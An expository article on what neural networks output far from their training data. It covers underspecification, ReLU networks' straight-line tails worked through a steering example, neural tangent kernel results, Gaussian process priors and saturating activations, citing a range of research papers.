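# What neural networks output far from their training data: predictions, actions and values

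## What a trained network is free to do on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into an output by alternating weighted sums with a simple nonlinear operation, which its hidden units carry out. A small network might take a flat's floor area and age and return a price. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. For the price network, the loss could be the average squared difference between the returned price and each flat's sale price.

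This arithmetic also works on flats unlike those in the examples. Suppose the examples stop at 200 square metres and someone types in 5,000. The network computes the same weighted sums and returns a price, with no error message. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a network performs the same operation on such inputs as on familiar ones. An input is off-distribution when the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce it. A model's default output is whatever it returns where the training data no longer constrain it, such as the price of the 5,000-square-metre flat.

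Some networks produce actions, or estimates that guide actions. A policy maps the current state to an action, for instance a camera image to a steering angle. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train one, would in this example teach the network to return the angle a human driver chose at each recorded video frame. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. In a board game, it might return the chance of winning after a given move. These networks have default outputs too. The policy returns some steering angle for a flooded road that no recorded driver met, and the value function returns some number for a move that nobody played.

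### Why the training data leave the far output open

The training loss is an average over the training examples, so two functions that agree on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on two functions that nearly match inside the training interval and diverge outside it. The sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but by 3π the sine is back at 0 and the polynomial has climbed to about 800. The researchers trained one network, with five hidden layers of tanh units, on sine values from the inner interval and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size inside the interval and 155.9% outside. Measured against the polynomial, its error outside was about 100%, so it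 had not continued the polynomial either. A second network, trained on the polynomial's values, behaved almost identically outside the interval. Both networks' outputs levelled off there, as one would expect of tanh units.

They then changed only the input, giving the network sin x and cos x instead of x. The error inside the training interval stayed at 0.3%, and the error outside it fell to 0.3%. Every point between π and 3π has the same sin x and cos x as a point in the training interval, so the person who chose these inputs had in effect specified how the function continues outside it.

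Real data behave similarly, though the right coordinates are not always enough. The same team predicted the orbital periods of exoplanets, training on planets close to their stars and testing on more distant ones. A network given orbital distance and stellar mass had an error of 6.9% on the near planets and 79.0% on the far ones. Linear regression on the logarithms of the same two quantities, which matches the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8% on the far planets. A network given those logarithms had the right coordinates but no rule for continuing in a straight line, and its error on the far planets was still 60.9%.

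More data from the training region give only limited help in choosing between functions that nearly agree there. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the region is ε, and n samples from it with noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that no test based on those samples, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) of identifying the true function, whichever of the two it is. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The ceiling rises with n, so enough data will eventually separate two candidates that differ at all inside the region, but no amount of data from the region will separate two that differ only outside it.

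Something other than the data therefore determines the output far from it. This is called inductive bias, and it includes everything apart from the examples that makes training end at one function and not another, such as the architecture (the arrangement of layers and the type of hidden unit), the initialisation (the random weights from which training starts) and the training algorithm. Some inductive bias is unavoidable because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says, deductive logic alone implies no relationship between seen and unseen data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a Bayesian account that separates the set of functions a model could learn from how strongly the model is biased towards each one. On that account, networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple functions. That may be right near the data,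 but it does not determine the output far away, since a sine and a short polynomial are both simple. Even if one continuation is simpler, someone still has to argue that it is the true one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that outputs far from the training data can depend heavily on accidents of a particular training run, as well as on the architecture. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference, and β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the model itself, so the model was exactly right, and fitted both numbers to the early part of the outbreak. The forecast depended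 on the value of D at which the fitting started, and two equally good fits could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They found a milder version of this in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. Each copy labelled about 76% of the ordinary test images correctly. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs disagreed on 16% of all the ordinary test images, but the fairer comparison is with ordinary images of the object types in ObjectNet, where they disagreed on 24.5%. Accuracy on ObjectNet was also only 26%, and copies that mislabel the same image can disagree by choosing different wrong labels. Even so, the seed visibly affected how the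 copies labelled photographs that were only moderately unfamiliar, and the ordinary test score did not reveal this.

For very wide networks, theory separates the accidental part from the rest. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, start from an earlier result that gives the output after training to convergence on inputs X with targets Y:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

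Here f₀ is the network before training, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly small changes in the weights affect the network's outputs on two inputs. The architecture determines Θ, and the random starting weights enter only through f₀, which averages to zero over many initialisations. The architecture and training data therefore determine a very wide network's average output on inputs far from that data, while any single network departs from the average by an amount that depends on its starting weights. The formula is approximate for networks in use because their width is finite.

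A guarantee about outputs far from the training data has to take into account how the network is trained as well as its architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread, have weights that fit the training data as well as possible but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. In the very wide networks the theory covers, gradient descent from an ordinary starting point does not lead to those weights.

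### Three senses of "far"

People use "far from the data" for at least three different things, and a result proved for one need not hold for another.

The first sense is a large input norm, meaning that the input is long when treated as a vector. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and receives some pixels brighter than any in training. Most theorems about far outputs use this sense, fixing a direction and letting the input grow along it. The norm is easy to measure but misses many unfamiliar inputs. Pixel values in an image file usually run from 0 to 255, so a photograph of something entirely new can have a norm no larger than that of a familiar scene. Checking whether an input lies outside the region the training points enclose doesn't help much either, because in high dimensions most test points lie outside it, as *Distributional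 Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes, and these include ordinary ones.

An input's probability density under the training distribution depends on the coordinates used to describe it, so low density is a flawed definition of "unfamiliar", even if it seems closer to the intended meaning. If y = g(x), the density at y is the density at x divided by |g′(x)|, so stretching a region lowers its density. Recording loudness in decibels instead of air pressure can therefore change which of two sounds has the lower density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives an example in which a simple order-preserving change of scale turns the denser of two points into the sparser one. The paper also proves that ranking inputs by density is the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are spread uniformly.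 This condition also depends on the coordinates, because inputs spread uniformly in one set need not be uniform in another.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to the images they were trained on. In the best-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes much of this to visual complexity, since simpler images tend to receive higher likelihoods. *Geometry over Density* (2026) calls the problem the "likelihood paradox".

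Distance can also refer to the network's own features, usually the activations just before the output layer. This sense is the most relevant for predicting an output, because the output layer receives only those activations. Distance in features can differ sharply from a person's idea of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A standard measure of feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had not needed features that distinguish dogs from cats to separate its three classes, so the dogs landed among the cats. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call the general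 problem "feature collapse", in which networks often map distinct inputs, familiar and unfamiliar, to the same place in feature space.

An input can also be far from the training data in norm but close in features. For example, if a network begins by normalising its input, multiplying every number in that input by ten leaves the features unchanged. So the theorem that the output of a ReLU network (one whose hidden units compute max(0, input)) eventually changes at a constant rate along a straight line doesn't predict the output for the dog photograph. And experiments in which classifiers' outputs return to a constant on strange images don't show what happens when a sensor reports a value a thousand times too large.

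### A model whose far output is stated in advance

By contrast, whoever sets up a Gaussian process can state before training what it will predict far from the data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, given by a prior mean (often zero) and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With a zero prior mean, training targets y and noise variance σ², the prediction at a new input x\* has mean k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*. Here K holds the kernel between every pair of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k\* holds the kernel between x\* and each training input. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two inputs and l is a chosen length. At d = 5l, this kernel has fallen to about four millionths. Far from the data, k\* is therefore almost zero, so the mean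 returns to the prior mean and the variance to the prior variance, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains.

A "principled prior" can therefore be defined as an output, with a degree of uncertainty, that someone specified before training and to which the model provably returns as the input moves away from the data. Such a prior can still be wrong. Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, objects that returning to an average is often a poor assumption. For example, if a pupil had very high grades in primary school, it is safer to predict good grades in college than the population average. Some Gaussian processes also don't return to an average. Ambrogioni argues that the return is guaranteed for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs and fade fast enough to have a finite integral, and constructs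 other kernels for which the prediction stays at the value of the nearest data point.

In the formula above, the average output of a very wide trained network is exactly the mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The difference is in how the kernel is chosen. Someone who picks the exponential kernel also picks what the model outputs far from the data, whereas Θ follows from an architecture that people chose for other reasons. For ReLU networks without normalisation, Θ grows with the size of the input instead of fading, so there is no prior level for the mean to return to.

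### What to ask of a network

Rocha and colleagues connect the main kinds of far behaviour to a few properties that anyone can read off a network and its input. It makes sense to ask about them in this order:

1. What kind of output does it have? A price or an estimated reward can take any value, so it can run away. Class probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the worst they can do is go to an extreme.
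2. What do its hidden units do at large inputs? ReLU units that are switched on keep growing in proportion to their input. Sigmoid and tanh units level off.
3. Does it normalise its activations? If it does, a very large input may reach the later layers at an ordinary size, and the answer to the second question matters much less.
4. Is the input far in raw size, or only in content? For size, the first three answers often settle the general shape of the output. For an input of ordinary size and strange content they mostly do not, because the output depends on where the features land, and finding that out usually means running the network and looking.

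## How to calculate where a ReLU network's output goes

A network's output far from its training data is easiest to calculate when the network has ReLU hidden units, no normalisation and an output that can take any value, such as a price or a steering angle. "Far" here means that the raw input keeps growing along a straight line. Anyone who has the weights can then calculate the output exactly, by hand if the network is small.

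### Why the network is made of flat pieces

A ReLU unit is either off, in which case it returns 0, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, only weighted sums remain, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this out with matrices. For an input x, let S₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for each one that is off, and let S₂ be the same for the second hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers returns

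f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ hold the weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, with slope V and offset a:

V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁

a = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃

Extra layers add more factors of the same kind. A function of the form Vx + a is called affine. Its graph is a straight line if x is one number and a flat sheet if x is a pair of numbers. V and a change only when some unit switches on or off, so the network is piecewise affine.

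The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat walls. Each region is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, so it is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

Hein and colleagues use these two facts to prove a lemma: for any input x, the scaled input βx stays in a single region once β is large enough. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, so the ray visits each region at most once. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one of them. V and a are constant there, so the output changes at a constant rate, the tail slope. The same argument works for a ray that starts somewhere other than the origin.

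Convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve the piecewise-affine form. Layer normalisation does not, because it divides by a number that depends on the input. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves a result that matches the lemma: along each direction, the output of a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a line whose slope and offset depend only on that direction. Both results hold whether the network is trained or has random weights.

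### A steering network worked in full

Suppose a small network steers a car. Its input x is the car's lateral offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right, and its output z is a steering command, negative for left. The recorded driving covers offsets from −1 to 1, and training ends at

z(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5 ReLU(−x − 0.5)

Between −0.5 and 0.5, this is z = −x. Two of the units switch on or off at x = 0, but their bends cancel, so the slope is −1 on both sides. To the right of 0.5, only ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5) are on, and they contribute the following:

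| Hidden unit | Input weight | Output weight | Contribution at x = 1 | Contribution at x = 10 | Contribution to the right-hand slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −4.75 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(−x − 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.25 | −14.75 | −1.5 |

The matrix formula gives the same answer. With one hidden layer, V is the output weights times S₁ times the input weights, which is (−1)(1) + (−0.5)(1) = −1.5. The offset is (−1)(0) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.25. For every x above 0.5, z(x) = −1.5x + 0.25, so z(1) = −1.25 and z(10) = −14.75. On the left, the tail is −1.5x − 0.25, so z(−10) = 14.75. The command at 10 metres is almost twelve times the command at 1 metre, although the recordings contain no offset above 1 metre.

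### The general recipe

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ and bᵢ are the input weights and bias of unit i, aᵢ is its output weight and c is the output bias. Suppose the input x = tv moves away from the origin in direction v as t grows. Once t is large enough, unit i is on if wᵢ·v is positive and off if it is negative.

- The tail slope is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·v) over the units that stay on. With a single input, this is output weight times input weight, summed over the units with positive input weights for the right-hand tail and over those with negative input weights for the left-hand tail.
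- The offset is c plus the sum of aᵢbᵢ over the same units. If wᵢ·v is exactly zero, the unit never switches and adds the constant aᵢ ReLU(bᵢ).
- The tail starts at the last switch. Unit i switches at t = −bᵢ/(wᵢ·v), and the largest of these values across all units, including those that switch off, is where the straight line begins.

The last switch can be far out. A unit with an input weight of 0.01 and a bias of −1 turns on only at x = 100, so measuring the slope between 20 and 50 would give the wrong slope for the tail. In a deep network, the easiest method is to evaluate the gradient of the output with respect to the input at a very distant point, which gives V there, then repeat this further out to check that V has stopped changing. Rocha and colleagues tested the sum on a trained network with 64 GELU units, which are smoother than ReLUs, and it agreed with the slopes they measured at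 x = 200 and x = −200.

### The same data with a different tail

The recipe uses a given set of weights, but many sets of weights can fit the same training data. For example, a fifth unit, c·ReLU(x − 2), could be added to the steering network. It returns 0 for every x below 2, so the network's outputs for x between −1 and 1 stay the same, as does the training loss. The right-hand tail slope becomes −1.5 + c. With c = 1.5, the steering command levels off at −2.75. With c = 3, it reaches +9.25 at x = 10, which steers a car that is already too far right further to the right.

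Gradient descent cannot correct a unit that is off on every training input. To lower the loss, it adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the training outputs, and this unit's weights have no effect. They stay at their initial values unless weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks them.

Units like this are common at the start of training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) describes the default in the software library PyTorch, which draws a single-input layer's weights and biases from the same uniform distribution. On average, a quarter of the units are then off on the whole interval from −1 to 1, because their bias is negative and larger in size than their input weight. Half of these turn on to the right of the data and half to the left. But output weights start small in a wide network and the random slopes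 partly cancel, so under this default these units change the right-hand tail slope by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.08, whatever the width. That is small compared with a slope of −1.5, although a different initialisation could make it much larger.

Other units are on across the whole training interval and switch off beyond it. Training does change these units, and each one is linear inside the interval. So even with the leftover units removed, the output can bend outside the data, and the lemma about rays doesn't limit how far out the last bend is.

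### What gradient descent adds

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines what training does to these tails. Its proofs rely on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the similarity measure Θ in the earlier formula for very wide networks. When gradient descent corrects the output on one training example, it changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so the outputs on those inputs change too. If the network's output on a training input x′ is too high by e, a small step of size η changes the output at x by about −η·e·Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights.

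In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change during training. The wider the network, the less each weight needs to change to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width Θ stays at its starting value. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed similarity function. Xu and colleagues use "NTK regime" to mean the conditions under which this is exactly true: infinite width, suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitely small training steps.

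For a ReLU network with one hidden layer (also called a "two-layer" network), the kernel corresponds to an explicit list of features. The input x includes an extra 1 to account for the bias. Each random direction w contributes two features, which are x itself and the number w·x if w·x ≥ 0, and zeros otherwise. The trained network is the combination of these features that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, plus a correction for the network's function before training.

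By Theorem 1, the output's slope along x = tv converges to a constant β_v as t grows. The error shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so it falls below any ε once t is of order 1/ε. The slope converges because the final 1 in the extended input (tv, 1) matters less as t grows, and each gate settles into the state it would have for (v, 0). The angle between (tv, 1) and (tv, 0) is arctan(1/t), and the share of gates that still differ is proportional to this angle. For random directions, that share is about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Once the gates have settled, every feature changes at a constant rate, and so does the output.

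Hein and colleagues' lemma cannot be used to prove this, because it needs a finite number of regions, and an infinitely wide network has no last point where a unit switches on or off. The constant hidden in Theorem 1's O(1/t) rate depends on the training data and the direction, so we can't tell from the rate how close to the data the line begins.

For that, Xu and colleagues turned to experiments on finite networks, in over 2,000 combinations of target function, data range and training settings. For each trained network they chose 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the data out to ten times the data's range beyond it, and fitted a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. (In the main text they write "always", but the 96% figure comes from their own appendix.)

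The fits are good evidence that the tails are nearly straight over long distances, but weaker evidence that the line begins at the edge of the data, because a function can curve or bend and still have a high R². Between x = 1 and x = 11, a straight line fitted to x² has an R² of 0.96, and one fitted to √x has 0.98. A function that stayed flat from 1 to 2 and then rose in a straight line would have an R² of 0.997.

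Far from the training data, a ReLU network's output follows a nearly straight line in each direction, so it has large errors on most curved targets. Xu and colleagues trained networks on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, with each input at most 0.5 or 1 in absolute value, and tested them on inputs up to 2, 5 or 10. The networks failed on all three with 20,000 training examples and a wide range of settings. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, because that function is straight along every ray from the origin.

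The size of the error is easy to estimate. Rocha and colleagues use the example of x² on the interval from −3 to 3, where the slope at the right-hand end is about 6. A ReLU network that continues at this slope returns about 6x − 9. At x = 6 this is 27, while the true value is 36. At x = 30 it is 171, while the true value is 900. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an engineering example, the gradual compression of soil under a load, which slows down and levels off. A ReLU network trained on the first two years had a typical error of 2 to 3 mm over that period. When the prediction was extended to ten years, the network's output kept growing in a straight line and the error rose to 104 mm.

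Ziomek and colleagues later extended the theory from two layers to any depth. They prove that for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks, there is some finite training set for which the average trained output grows without limit. The result doesn't cover every training set, because growth from different training points can cancel. In their experiments, finite ReLU networks trained on a sinusoid, a line and a parabola typically continued the output's trend near the edge of the data. Adding a single layer-normalisation step prevented the growth.

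### Which line training picks

The architecture guarantees that a finite ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line, and training determines which line and how soon it starts. Rocha and colleagues point out that people often conflate these claims, although the flat regions describe what the architecture can represent and the NTK describes what gradient descent converges to.

In the paper's experiment, a network with 12 hidden units learned to fit x² between −3 and 3, first from 5 evenly spaced points and eventually from 150. The number of bends it used rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from using the data to place the bends better, and beyond the data nothing guides their placement.

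"Continue the local trend" is therefore a reasonable first guess at the tail, but there is more than one way to define that trend. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives an exact answer for networks with a single input, one hidden layer and an added linear term. The result covers the networks that pass through every data point with the smallest possible sum of squared weights on their hidden units, which is roughly what a vanishingly small weight decay would favour. Every one of them follows the line through the last two data points to infinity.

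Jin and Montúfar get a different curve for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent without weight decay. If the starting weights and biases come from suitable uniform distributions, the change that training makes to the network is close to a natural cubic spline, the smooth curve through given points with the least total squared curvature. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), ignoring the starting function, Hanin's networks leave the last point with a slope of 1 and the spline leaves it with a slope of 1.25. The spline is steeper there because it bends upward between the last two points, where its average slope is 1. Continued in a straight line to x = 12, the two give 11 and 13.5, and the gap keeps growing with distance even though both pass through every data point. Jin and Montúfar's theorem for a single input covers only the range of the data, so continuing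 the spline in a straight line is an extra assumption.

Noise makes the choice of line less reliable. Suppose the last two recorded offsets in the steering data are 0.98 and 1.00, and the driver's command varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. The slope of the line through those two points has a standard deviation of about 3.5, more than twice the true slope. A network that passed exactly through noisy data could therefore follow almost any line beyond the data.

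Networks used in practice probably do better than this. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with a single input cannot pass through every noisy point when it is trained by gradient descent with a typical step size. Training settles on smoother functions, and the gap between their training and test error vanishes as the amount of data grows. But this guarantee holds only strictly inside the range of the data, so it does not cover the edge, whose trend the network continues beyond the data.

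The starting weights also affect the line, because the network's function before training already has random tail slopes. Two networks that differ only in their random seed will therefore usually have different tails, and the gap between their outputs grows in proportion to distance from the training data.

### Distance from the origin and distance from the data

In Theorem 1, t is the distance from the origin, which matters when the data are not centred there. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the case where the whole training set is very far from the origin and the network is evaluated near the origin. The input is again far from the data, but the output of the infinitely wide network is quadratic instead of linear. The curvature is zero along some directions, and a finite network can only approximate the curve with short straight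 pieces.

Jin and Montúfar's work suggests why the origin is special. In their account, gradient descent fits the data while minimising squared curvature multiplied by a penalty that depends on position. If the starting weights and biases are Gaussian with equal spread, the penalty is proportional to (1 + x²)², so the same squared curvature is penalised a hundred times as heavily at x = 3 as at x = 0. The penalty is larger far from the origin because fewer units start with a bend there.

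This can matter when a network takes the calendar year as a raw number, because all its training data is then about 2,000 units from the origin. Later years move the input away from the origin, as in Theorem 1, whereas much earlier years move it towards the region where Kim finds curvature. Subtracting the average year from every input centres the data on the origin, so the output again has straight tails on both sides.

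All of these infinite-width results also assume that Θ stays fixed during training, which isn't true for many useful networks. Jin and Montúfar contrast this kernel regime with an adaptive regime, in which the weights move far enough to change the features. In the adaptive regime, the kernel no longer predicts the slope. The lemma about rays and the recipe for adding up the slope still hold, because both apply to the final weights regardless of how training produced them.

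### When the line is the right one

A straight tail is correct if the target is also straight and the data are varied enough for the network to find the right slope. Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. They assume that the training distribution covers a connected set of inputs that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube around the origin. With d inputs, the network matches the target exactly when trained on just 2d points, made up of d mutually perpendicular points and their opposites. Xu and colleagues checked the exact match by computing the infinite-width solution for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision each time.

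Ordinary linear regression needs only d independent points, and they don't have to include opposites. A ReLU network needs more, as the steering network shows. Units with positive input weights produce its right-hand tail, and units with negative input weights produce its left-hand tail. If all the recordings had positive offsets, ReLU(−x) would be off for all of them, so training would not correct its slope. With many inputs, the set of units that stay on depends on the direction, and opposite directions share none.

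Experiments by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. When they fixed one input at 0.1 during training, or kept some inputs always positive or always negative, errors on distant test points were much larger than with training data from all directions. They connect this to spurious correlations, such as camels appearing only in deserts in a collection of photographs. Some combinations of features are then missing, so the condition in Theorem 2 fails.

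The "all directions" condition applies to the training distribution rather than the sample, so it can be met even when there are many inputs. Some of the experiments used 32 inputs and 10,000 examples. Thirty-two inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations of positive and negative signs, so the sample reached at most about one in 430,000 of them. The networks still extrapolated linear targets well when the distribution had no missing directions.

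Rocha and colleagues generalise from linear targets to piecewise-affine ones and name two conditions for successful extrapolation. The architecture must be able to express the target exactly (representability), and the training data must determine which of the functions it can express is the right one (observability). As a positive control, they use the absolute value |x|, for which the theory predicts success. It equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so two hidden units represent it exactly, and its only bend is at 0. A ReLU network trained on a bounded interval around 0 recovers it and extrapolates with essentially zero error.

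The paper's counterexample is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. It satisfies representability because a ReLU network can represent the whole sawtooth. But if the training data cover only three teeth, the network does not produce the other forty-seven, because their bends lie outside the data. A piecewise-affine target is therefore observable only if every bend lies within the training region.

From this pattern of successes and failures, Rocha and colleagues conclude that representation causes the failures, and that poor optimisation or too little data would have made networks fail more uniformly. The sawtooth and |x| support the view that no amount of data from the training region can make up for a missing piece. But training matters more than this argument suggests. Even when a network can represent the target and the training region contains all the target's bends, training must also leave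 no unwanted bends outside that region. The five-unit steering network, for example, has an extra bend at x = 2 that no training example can reveal. The sum of absolute values also meets both conditions, yet Xu and colleagues found that success on it depended more on the training settings than success on linear targets did.

Networks can also extrapolate some curved functions to moderate distances. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves a result about very smooth functions of many inputs, with training data from a box in which every input runs from −1 to 1. If the function depends weakly enough on most of its inputs, the error on a larger box shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows. In one of the paper's experiments, a fully connected network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and its error outside the training range fell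 with more data, though more slowly than the error inside. The theorem covers specially constructed families of tanh networks that grow with the amount of data, and the larger box has a limited size. It therefore doesn't contradict the straight tails of a fixed ReLU network, which determine the output only when the input goes far enough.

Collecting a little data just past the boundary can also reveal the right continuation. Aguilar and colleagues return to their two candidate functions, which differ by only ε inside the training region, and suppose that the functions move apart at a rate of at least r from the boundary outwards. Over a strip of width √3·ε/r beyond the boundary, the root-mean-square difference is then at least ε. For two steering functions that differ by 0.01 within the data and separate by 0.5 per metre outside it, the strip is only 3.5 centimetres wide. Telling them apart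 still takes enough examples to overcome the noise, and data from a strip that ends at x = 1.035 can't reveal a bend that begins at x = 2.

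## How other activations and normalisation layers change the result

A ReLU network's tails are straight because each ReLU that stays on keeps growing in proportion to its input. Other hidden units give tails of other shapes, which we can find in the same way, by holding the trained weights fixed, letting the raw input grow along a straight line, and adding up what each unit contributes once its behaviour has settled.

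### Units that level off

A saturating activation levels off in both directions. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), approaches 0 for large negative z and 1 for large positive z, while tanh approaches −1 and 1. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer of sigmoid units:

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ sigmoid(wᵢx + bᵢ)

As x increases, every unit with a positive input weight wᵢ approaches 1 and every unit with a negative one approaches 0, so the output levels off at c plus the sum of aᵢ over the units with positive input weights. As x decreases, the output levels off at c plus the sum of aᵢ over the units with negative input weights. With tanh units, the output approaches c + S on the right and c − S on the left, where S is the sum of aᵢ·sign(wᵢ). The biases bᵢ affect how soon each unit levels off, but not the values the output approaches.

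With several inputs, the output levels off at a value that depends on the direction. Adding layers changes little, because once the first hidden layer has levelled off, all later layers receive constant inputs. A single saturating layer bounds the output even if the other layers use ReLUs, as long as every path from input to output passes through it.

The training data do not determine the height of the plateau, because many units are still partway between their limits at the training inputs. Suppose the driver in the steering example always responds to an offset of x metres with the command −x, and the recordings again cover offsets from −1 to 1 metre. A network that computes −4 tanh(x/4) returns −0.98 at 1 metre, and one that computes −10 tanh(x/10) returns −0.997. Both fit the recordings well, but their right-hand plateaus are −4 and −10. Neither the last training value, −1, nor the training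 mean, 0, would have been a good guess for either plateau.

In general, −A tanh(x/A) misses the driver's command at 1 metre by about 1/(3A²), so a better fit puts the plateau further from anything in the data. The output follows the driver's line for some distance before levelling off. At 10 metres, the network with a plateau of −10 still returns −7.6, so someone testing it only at moderate distances could mistake it for a ReLU network.

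Rocha and colleagues measured the plateaus of a network with 64 sigmoid units trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its two tails levelled off near 20 and 23, although the target is 9 at both ends of that interval and averages 3 over it. The plateaus differ because different units are on at each end. Both exceed 9 because the target rises outward with a slope of 6 at the edges, and the units that produce this rise have not yet reached their limits there, so they keep rising beyond the data. The extra 11 to 14 is about what a slope of 6 would add if x moved another 2 past the edge.

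Rocha and colleagues describe the sigmoid network's error as bounded, but in this experiment only its output is bounded. A bounded output keeps the error bounded only when the target is bounded too. At x = 30 the target is 900, so the error is roughly 880, compared with 729 for the straight ReLU tail worked out earlier.

### A settlement forecast with three activations

In the earlier soil settlement example, from *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, the target is bounded. The true settlement after t years is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres, which levels off at 100. The paper compares three networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, that differ only in their activation. All three closely fitted the 20 observations from the first two years.

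At year ten, the true settlement was 99.3 mm. The ReLU network returned about 290 mm, and the tanh and sigmoid networks returned 60 to 61 mm. Over years two to ten, the root-mean-square error was 104 mm for the ReLU network and 32 mm for the other two.

The saturating networks did better on this measure, but they predicted that settlement had nearly stopped when more than a third of it was still to come. Their plateau is slightly below the true settlement at year two (63 mm) and far above the two-year average (37 mm). In the x² experiment, the plateaus were more than twice the last training value, so that value does not reliably predict the plateau, though it is sometimes close.

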